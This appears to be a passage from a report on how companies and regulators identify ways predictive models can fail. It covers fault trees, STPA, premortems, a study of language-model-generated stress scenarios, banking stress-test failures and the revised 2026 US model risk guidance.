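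*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart. An analyst can look for such shared causes in a fault tree by checking whether the same cause appears on both sides of an "and". They are easier to miss in an FMEA table, where each failure has its own row.

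Fault trees also suit the reverse stress test described earlier, in which a house-buying company would fail if its 500 houses sold for 3.7% less than predicted. Working backwards from that loss, an analyst might list a national fall in prices, a rise in mortgage rates, or a model that overvalues the houses whose owners accept its offers. The loss could also happen in a healthy market if the company put so many houses up for sale in the same few districts that they competed with each other.

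### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every component may work as designed. Analysts treat the system as a set of people and machines that control a process, and look for ways in which the control could go wrong:

1. They state the losses they want to avoid, such as patients going without a bed.
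2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, showing the instructions each controller gives and the information each receives.
3. For each instruction, they ask what harm would follow if nobody gave it, if someone gave it in the wrong circumstances, if it came too early or too late, or if it stopped too soon or lasted too long.
4. They work out why a controller might act in that way, given what the controller would believe at the time.

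Suppose managers give the hospital's instruction to cancel planned operations in time during a winter surge. Admissions fall because the patients due for surgery stay at home. The developers refit the model every week, so after several quiet weeks it forecasts low demand, and managers book fewer nurses. When operations start again, with a backlog of patients, the hospital is short of staff.

In this example the data were accurate, the refitting worked as planned and the managers followed the forecast. A team doing an FMEA could easily miss the problem, since no part failed. Analysts using STPA have a better chance of finding it, because their diagram shows that the managers' decisions affect the data behind the next forecast.

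STPA does not estimate how likely a failure is, so it does little to help the hospital decide which failures to prepare for first. The results also depend on what the analysts include in the diagram. If they leave out the care homes, they won't ask what would happen if the homes stopped accepting patients.

### The premortem

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise in which a team assumes that the project it is planning has just failed, and then thinks of plausible reasons. A premortem needs no diagram and can take less than an hour. Klein recommends it partly because people who know about a project's weaknesses are often reluctant to mention them during planning, and a premortem makes it safe to do so.

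The hospital's team might imagine that it is February and patients are sleeping in corridors because the forecast was too low. A nurse might write that ward staff record discharges several hours late in busy weeks, so the model's data are worst when the hospital needs them most. A manager might write that the finance department used the low summer forecasts as a reason to close the spare ward. Each of these facts may be unknown to everyone else, including whoever would have drawn the fault tree.

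Zillow might have benefited from this kind of exercise. If the investors' allegations are true, some employees knew that managers were raising offers above the algorithm's prices and could have named that as a possible cause of failure.

A premortem can't reveal what nobody in the room knows. It also gives the team no systematic way to notice that they have missed a whole category of causes, such as events outside the hospital.

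### Causes that nobody misses

In a 1978 paper called *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice a missing category. They showed students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a version with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

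The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. If people who saw a shortened tree had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table uses the figures in *Facts vs. Fears*. Its last column, calculated for this report, is the share of the missing failures that people moved to "all other problems".

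| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | Actual "other" | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

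People attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore hide some of the reasons a system might fail and also make the system look safer.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics accounted for 41% of the missing failures, while students shown the same shortened tree accounted for 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, so the difference is uncertain, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened tree, though they still didn't adjust completely.

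The simplest explanation for why people give too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree is that causes are harder to think of when they aren't listed. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. People may be unsure where categories begin and end, and so count some of the missing causes under the remaining branches. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would make the mistake fairly reasonable, but a hospital would still be in danger if its staff trusted an incomplete list.

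The way analysts divide up a list also affects people's judgments. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people thought it was more important. A hospital that lists five kinds of computer fault and a single entry for "epidemic" may therefore spend too much time on computer faults.

These experiments measured how people judge a list that someone else has made, which is easier than making one. They also had no record of why cars actually fail to start, so they used the estimates of people who saw the full tree as the standard of comparison. Even so, they are good evidence against showing colleagues a finished list and asking whether anything is missing.

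Having people write their own lists first is probably better. The overlap between independent lists can give a rough idea of how many failure modes are missing. Suppose the nurses list 20 failure modes and the developers list 15, with 10 on both lists. The developers found half of the nurses' 20, so if they also found half of all failure modes, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about five that neither group thought of.

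The true number of failure modes is probably higher than this estimate. The calculation assumes that the developers are no more likely to find a failure mode the nurses found than any other. In practice, some failures are much easier than others for both groups to find, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are.

People also have to decide how large each change could be. According to Slovic and colleagues, when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20–50% of the time instead of 2%. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

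Recent experience can make the ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. A hospital makes the same mistake if it treats its worst winter in five years as the worst possible.

### Tests of the premortem

Many descriptions of the premortem include the claim that it improves people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%. *The premortem* quotes this claim, which refers to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They tested whether treating an event as certain changes the reasons people give for it.

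The claimed 30 per cent increase is in the number of reasons people give, not in their accuracy. Researchers can count and classify the reasons given for an imagined event, but they can't measure how many are correct, because the event has no real causes. The extra reasons would be useful only if some of them described real dangers.

In a later experiment, reported in *The premortem*, Veinott and colleagues in 2010 had 178 university students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. They divided the students among five conditions, which included a premortem, a list of arguments for and against the plan, and a list of arguments against it only. The premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

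The experiment is good evidence that a premortem changes how people feel about a plan. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and these students never found out whether the plan would have worked. The later rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the students may have repaired real weaknesses, or they may have felt reassured because they had an answer to every problem they had thought of.

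*Improving Planning*, a thesis on the premortem, describes a field experiment in which 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises. They used a premortem in half of the exercises and the standard military way of evaluating a plan in the other half. Because the cadets carried out their plans, researchers can compare results as well as opinions. Still, a method could help cadets avoid mistakes in a short exercise without helping a hospital foresee a change that none of its staff has experienced.

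### Economic scenarios from language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce a long list of possible failures in seconds. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) examines how well they write economic scenarios for stress tests. It first appeared in December 2025, and a revised version uses models that Soleimani ran in August 2026.

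Soleimani wrote 30 prompts, each describing a kind of crisis, and used them to request severe but coherent scenarios for the seven G7 countries at the end of 2027. Each scenario had to include figures for economic growth, inflation and interest rates, an explanation, and the industries most at risk. Soleimani ran each combination of prompt and country with and without recent news, and with and without economic data from similar countries, for a total of 840 scenarios per run. Soleimani did two runs with GPT-5.6-luna, a compact OpenAI model, and one with Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024.

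A program then rejected scenarios with impossible or contradictory figures, such as inflation above 20%. It accepted 838 scenarios from each GPT run and 744 from Llama. Soleimani compared the accepted figures with the International Monetary Fund's forecasts and current interest rates, and calculated each scenario's effect on two investment portfolios.

Nearly all of GPT's scenarios passed, but other checks showed that it mostly chose a figure for the loss of economic growth near the middle of the range suggested in each prompt, despite instructions not to. The table shows the average loss of growth in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

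| Severity label | GPT-5.6-luna | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | 2.0 (0.3) | 2.8 (1.8) |
| Severe | 4.0 (0.5) | 4.0 (2.0) |
| Systemic | 6.3 (0.6) | 5.4 (2.9) |

When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges, the average loss of growth in GPT's scenarios fell from 3.85 points to 2.20, and the scenarios became much more alike. The ten worst scenarios for the main portfolio all came from one prompt, about a currency and funding crisis spreading from emerging markets. Without it, the worst cases would have looked milder.

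GPT chose a fairly similar depth of recession for every country. Growth fell 4.1 points short of the forecast in the United States and 3.5 points short in Italy, but this difference arose mostly because the forecast for the United States was higher.

Llama's figures varied more but were often inconsistent. Llama had to give both the new level of each figure and its change from the starting point. In 90% of Llama's accepted scenarios, at least one change was wrong by more than half a percentage point, while GPT's arithmetic was always right.

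The explanations were a poor guide to the numbers. Soleimani used another program to rate how severe each explanation sounded, then compared the ratings with the loss of growth. The correlation was about 0.12 for GPT and 0.06 for Llama. Nobody had checked the program's ratings against economists' judgment, so the true relation may be stronger. But a committee that reads only the explanations could approve a scenario that is described as a catastrophe but has mild figures.

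The estimated portfolio losses are even less certain than the scenarios. In the main GPT run, the losses averaged about four times a benchmark based on past returns, which is the loss an investor would exceed in one quarter out of twenty. This calculation assumes that share prices fall by 3.5% for each percentage point of lost growth. Soleimani tried to estimate that figure from 43 quarters of American data, but the plausible range included zero.

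The main finding probably applies beyond economics. If the hospital asks for a winter in which admissions rise by 20–40%, a model like GPT-5.6-luna may well answer 30%, and managers would learn nothing from that agreement about what to expect. Soleimani tested only two compact models and ran GPT with reasoning turned off. Stronger models may choose sizes that depend less on the requested range, but that would be an improvement only if the sizes were also realistic.

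Soleimani recommends that people set the severity of a crisis and use the language model to explain how it might spread and which industries it would affect. A reverse stress test can supply the severity. The house-buying company could ask a model for twenty ways its houses might sell for 3.7% less than predicted, then check each suggestion itself.

A second run of the same model is a poor substitute for an independent list. The two GPT runs shared only 57% of their scenario titles, but their ten most frequently mentioned industries were identical. If a planner treated such runs as independent and used their overlap to estimate what was missing, the combined list would look almost complete. The runs overlap because they come from the same model, which would miss the same kinds of failure each time.

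### Events without a precedent

Soleimani chose the 30 kinds of crisis, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model can list one that its user has overlooked. A model trained on accounts of the past might still do so, because an event that is new to a company may have happened elsewhere.

Most of the changes that caused models to fail in 2020 and 2022 had some precedent, so a language model with broad knowledge could have suggested them. The hospital's five years of records may contain no pandemic, but a language model has probably learned from many descriptions of the 1918 influenza and the 2003 SARS outbreak. Opendoor's transactions included no period with mortgage rates at 7%, but any history of American housing covers one. The weather model described earlier had a similar advantage when it forecast strong storms in one ocean after learning from strong storms in another.

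A language model can also combine familiar events in ways that nobody has described. Some of these combinations will be important, but there are too many to examine. Forty events make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. The hospital could calculate roughly how many beds each event would require, and look closely only at the combinations that would need more than its 400 beds. This works less well when the events interact, as when an epidemic also keeps nurses at home.

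Failures with an unfamiliar mechanism are harder to foresee. Slovic and colleagues point out that farmers and governments were using the insecticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects. Even if a language model had been trained on everything written at the time, its training data would have contained no account of them. The model might still have inferred the danger from what chemists and biologists knew, as a person might have. But its users would have had to pick out that suggestion from many wrong ones that sounded equally plausible.

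What people choose to write about may also distort a model's list. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which published about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. A language model trained on such material might list cyberattacks and earthquakes ahead of ward staff recording discharges late. A premortem with the nurses would be a better way to find that problem.

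Soleimani did not have experts rate the scenarios or check them against later events, and proposes either test as future work. The second would mean generating scenarios for a past period and scoring them against what happened. The model's training would have to end before that period began. A model trained after 2020, for example, would be useless for a test on that year because its training data could include the pandemic. The test would also need a limit on the number of scenarios, since a long enough list would include almost anything. Researchers could also compare the model's list with one that experts wrote at the same date and under the same limit. Without those conditions, the comparison would favour whichever side had more information or more guesses.

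## Why developers seldom have a complete list

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the answers of 17 British banks and nine foreign banks with operations in the UK, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, but the Bank left them out because they were too few to represent their industry.

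Most of the eight questions were about budgets, plans and outside suppliers. One asked how the pandemic had affected existing applications in ten areas, including hiring, financial crime and model performance. Nine of the 26 banks (about 35%) reported that model performance had suffered.

The survey didn't measure how much accuracy the models lost or what this cost. A bank with one slightly worse marketing model would count the same as a bank whose credit models had all failed. The other 17 banks may have had more reliable models, or they may not have known yet that their models had become less accurate. A lender finds out that a loan is bad when the borrower stops paying, and in August 2020 many borrowers had permission to postpone their mortgage payments.

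The Bank of England also didn't ask whether anyone had listed such an event in advance. Its later summary, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), attributes the poor performance to a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data alone, and calls for more continuous monitoring. A commercial bank could have calculated in 2019 how a sudden rise in unemployment would affect its credit model, even though nobody could have forecast the date from such data. Bankers, regulators and developers have given several explanations for why companies often don't make such calculations.

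### Calm records

In February 2009, Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, told a conference on stress testing that 2008 might be remembered as the year stress testing failed. In *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009), he puts part of the blame on the records banks and regulators used. The years from 1998 to 2007 had been unusually calm. Over the long run, British economic growth had varied about four times as much as in that decade, unemployment five times and inflation seven times.

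British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. In the 25 years before 2007, the lowest economic growth was −1.4%. Over the much longer record that Haldane examined, the average once-in-25-years result was −3.8%. A bank that relied on the recent period would have prepared for a recession little more than a third as deep as that average.

Having a lot of data didn't help because, as Haldane observes, banks used it to fit their models very precisely to a period that turned out to be exceptional. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said the bank was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily losses followed a normal distribution, a loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe. Haldane says the simpler explanation is that the model was wrong.

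Haldane also blames disaster myopia, the tendency to give an event a lower probability the longer ago it last happened, and eventually to treat it as impossible. The three crises Haldane considers truly systemic began in 1987, 1998 and 2007, so many of the people building models when one crisis began would never have worked through the previous one.

Slow outcomes make it even harder to learn from mistakes. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two US bank regulators, recommends that banks add "early warning" measures for models that forecast far ahead, because a proper backtest takes so long to accumulate data. A house-buying company, for example, could track the first offers it receives on each house. It would then learn of a problem some weeks before the final sale, though it would already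 own the house.

### Too many combinations

Suppose a house-buying company relies on twelve assumptions, such as the cost of renovation, the time to sale and the interest rate on its loan. If each can turn out as expected, bad or very bad, there are

3¹² = 531,441

possible cases. A computer can run all of them through a profit formula in seconds. The slow part is working out how the shocks would affect each other, which usually takes someone who knows the business. At ten minutes a case, one person would need about 46 years.

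The company could look only at shocks to two assumptions at a time. There are 66 pairs, and each assumption in a pair can be bad or very bad, which makes 66 × 2 × 2 = 264 cases. At ten minutes each, they would take 44 hours, or roughly a week's work. Shocks to a single assumption add another 24 cases.

How much this shortcut misses depends on how the losses combine. If they add up, the 24 single shocks are enough to calculate the loss in all 531,441 cases. If two shocks make each other worse, testing the 264 pairs should reveal it. But some failures happen only when three shocks coincide. For example, a company that owns houses may be able to survive a fall in house prices by waiting for them to recover. If its loan falls due in the meantime, it can borrow elsewhere. If other lenders have stopped lending but prices are normal, it can sell houses to repay the loan. The company can survive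 any two of these shocks, but all three together would ruin it. Checking every set of three shocks would add 1,760 cases.

Haldane cites a survey from 2005, before the financial crisis, by the Committee on the Global Financial System, a group of central bankers. It found that very few firms tested several shocks together.

The count also covers only the twelve listed assumptions. A thirteenth would triple the total number of cases but add only 48 pairs, which is manageable. Noticing that an assumption is missing is harder, and the fault-tree experiments described earlier suggest that even experienced mechanics are bad at it.

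### Models that change their own market

A list can also go out of date because companies act on their models. Between October 1998 and June 2007, banks' balance sheets more than tripled, while their models indicated that risk was under control. Haldane estimates that if a firm had used the calm decade's data in mid-2007 to price insurance that pays out only when share prices fall by more than half, the price would have been about 90% too low. Cheap protection encourages people to take more risk, and Haldane thinks this may have contributed to the credit boom. If so, the models helped to create a financial system more fragile than the one in their data. This explanation is plausible, but one episode doesn't test it, since a boom on that scale has many causes.

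Banks also depended on each other in ways that none of them could observe. Value at risk, a common measure of a bank's risk, is the loss the bank should exceed only a small share of the time. When Haldane recalculated it for British banks, assuming that other institutions were in trouble at the same time, the median bank's value at risk rose by about 40%, and for some banks it almost doubled. To understand what the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers would do, a bank would have needed to know who owed what to whom across the whole system. It could not have learned this by brainstorming internally, and Haldane suggests that the authorities may have to provide the information.

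Using the same model can link companies that have no dealings with each other. Bholat and colleagues warn that if several banks buy a model from one supplier, they may all react to an event in the same way. Similarly, if three house-buying companies owned many houses in one city and used similar models, they might all cut their asking prices in the same week, and each company's sales would then lower the other two companies' house valuations. A developer who examined only one company's assumptions would have no reason to list this failure.

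### Assumptions that belong to nobody

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies, most of them large multinational technology firms, between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as a system that treats some groups unfairly, rather than on failures caused by changes in the world, but they also had to list what could go wrong with a model before it did.

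The interviewer introduced two of the methods from the previous section, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Each introduction took about five minutes and used an example from outside machine learning (a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA). The practitioners then gave their first impressions and described how they would apply each method to a system they had assessed.

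Many of them liked FMEA's fixed order of steps, and a few said it resembled exercises they already did. They liked that STPA starts from the people a system could harm and what those people could lose. They also found it useful to have STPA's standard list of ways an instruction can go wrong. Some wanted to do this work earlier in development.

The practitioners were mostly unsure where to begin and where to stop. FMEA goes through a system part by part, but a large model has no obvious parts, because the same numbers inside it contribute to many functions. STPA needs a diagram of the system, and they weren't sure where to draw its boundary. Both methods seemed hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. One researcher also questioned whether anyone could score the likelihood of some risks without knowing if the chance is 10% or 90%.

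Other problems came from how companies divide work. One researcher said it was very difficult to "get people to write down a model of the entire system". A product manager didn't know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test dataset represented the people who would use the product. Others said a team that assesses part of a system may have no power to act on what it finds.

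Departments can easily overlook an important assumption when each knows only part of the business. In the invented house-buying company, the developers are responsible for the price forecast, the renovation team knows that builders have started turning down work, and the finance department knows when the lender can demand its money back. Each may assume that somebody else has considered what happens if both problems arise at once. The disputed causes of Zillow's losses also lie partly outside its pricing model. When a company buys its model from a supplier, people outside the company have made some of the assumptions. Bholat and colleagues found that small British banks were relying more on outside suppliers during the pandemic, and warn that the detailed knowledge of how such a model was developed stays outside the bank.

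The interviews are better evidence about these obstacles than about the two methods, because the practitioners dealt with the obstacles at work but had only just learned about the methods. None of them had expertise in safety engineering, and none carried out a full analysis. The researchers, several of whom worked at Google, found participants through their own contacts and through recommendations, so the answers may not represent the industry. Rismani and colleagues cite an earlier, more pessimistic study of eight people, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine-learning systems.

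### Little reward for bad news

Some companies may have short lists because nobody wants a longer one. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator began a series of seminars with financial firms about stress testing. Officials learned that the shocks the firms routinely tested were very modest. According to Haldane, one banker explained that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests and show them to management, because in a severe shock the staff would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank.

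This is a single remark that an official recalled several years later. It is still fairly persuasive, because the banker had little to gain by saying it to a regulator, and the reasoning makes sense for an individual employee. If a severe shock has a 5% chance of happening each year, a manager who ignores the risk and stays for three years has an 86% chance of leaving before one happens. In the meantime, the manager's department can lend more than a cautious rival's.

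The practitioners in the interviews described a milder version of the same conflict. Companies reward product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, and looking for risks can slow both down. One ethics analyst said this work doesn't generate revenue and can delay a launch. A product manager thought engineers would assess risks themselves only if companies dramatically changed what they reward.

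The 2011 American guidance warns that complaints from people who use a model every day will be one-sided, because they are less likely to question an error that works in their favour. At a house-buying company, purchasing managers with a monthly target would soon complain about valuations that were too low, since owners would refuse the offers. They would have less reason to complain about valuations that were too high, since these would make the target easier to meet.

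### Limiting losses without naming the cause

A company that can't get a complete list can instead measure how fast its losses would grow as conditions got worse, whatever the reason, and limit the size of its business accordingly. Schmieder, Kinda, Taleb and colleagues (2012) proposed such a test in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* and applied it to banks and public debt. They regard an ordinary stress test as a first-order test because it estimates the loss from a given shock, and that estimate can mislead if the model is wrong or its parameters are uncertain. Their "second order stress test" looks for losses that accelerate as the shock gets larger.

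The invented house-buying company shows why acceleration matters. It owns 500 houses, expects to make $4,200 on each, and loses $3,880 a house for every 1% that resale prices fall short of the prediction. A second company, also invented, has an identical set of houses and a loan. If prices fall more than 4% short, its lender demands repayment, and the company has to sell quickly for another 5% less.

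| Shortfall in resale prices | Loss without the loan | Loss with the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| 4% | $5.7 million | $5.7 million |
| 6% | $9.5 million | $19.2 million |

In an ordinary stress test at 4%, both companies lose $5.7 million. A simple second-order test compares that loss with the average of the losses at 2% and 6%. For the company without the loan, the average is also $5.7 million, so its losses grow at a steady rate. For the company with the loan, the average is $10.5 million, so planners who slightly underestimate the shock will badly underestimate the loss.

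The companies can then limit how many houses they hold. If each can afford to lose $5 million and wants to survive a 6% shortfall, the first can hold 262 houses and the second only 129. They don't have to predict the cause of the shortfall, because these limits work equally well whether it comes from a recession, a rise in mortgage rates or a model that overvalues houses.

This addresses the problem of combinations well, because many different events can cause the same shortfall and one calculation covers them all. But someone still has to choose what to vary. A test that varies only resale prices would miss a new law that stopped the company from selling its houses for a year. The calculation also has to include the lender's right to demand repayment, and the person doing the calculation may never have read the loan contract.

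The result of the test also depends on which shortfalls are tried. If the second company had tried only 1%, 2% and 3%, its losses would have grown steadily and it would have looked as safe as the first. Even losses that grow steadily can be too large. The company without the loan passes the second-order test, yet if it had 500 houses, a 6% shortfall would cost it nearly twice what it can afford.

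A limit that ignores causes can also cost more than a specific precaution. The first company gives up about $1 million of expected profit on each round of purchases by holding 262 houses instead of 500. The second could perhaps negotiate a loan that its lender can't recall early, but only if somebody had identified the loan as the problem. A company that knows the cause can also watch for it. A limit doesn't change managers' incentives either. Those who would rather not see a severe stress test have the same reasons to oppose a limit on purchases.

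### What American supervisors ask of banks

Regulators can apply some of the pressure that is missing inside a company. For fifteen years, the main American guidance on banks' models was the 2011 document from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. It said that banks should test models with extreme inputs and in scenarios outside ordinary expectations, to find where the models stop working. If a model proved unreliable in some conditions, managers should consider changing it, relying on it less or limiting its use.

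On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that document with shorter and less specific guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says it will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Should include scenarios outside ordinary expectations and extreme inputs | "May include" tests on later periods and comparisons of alternative assumptions |
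| Combined changes | Recommends varying several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions | Asks banks to consider how models interact and share assumptions, but doesn't mention varying inputs together |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Responsibility | Calls for clear roles and independent critics with the power to get changes made | Keeps both, and warns of conflicting incentives between developers and validators |

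The new guidance therefore addresses the problem of ownership about as directly as the old guidance did, but it no longer tells banks to look for the extreme conditions in which a model breaks down. Banks also don't have to follow it. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the change, supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not complying. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

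The agencies explain the change by saying that banks differ, and a practice that suits one may be wasteful at another. That is reasonable for models that have little influence on a bank's decisions. But for the most important models, Haldane's seminar suggests that some banks will run severe tests only if someone outside the bank asks to see them. Any effect on banks' testing may not be visible until the next serious downturn.

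The April guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework that deals mainly with these systems. It uses the US administration's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and covers testing, monitoring and accountability, among other subjects. But it doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The April principles still apply to ordinary predictive models, according to the framework (OCC, 2026). House-buying companies are not banks, so none of these documents covers the models that price their offers.
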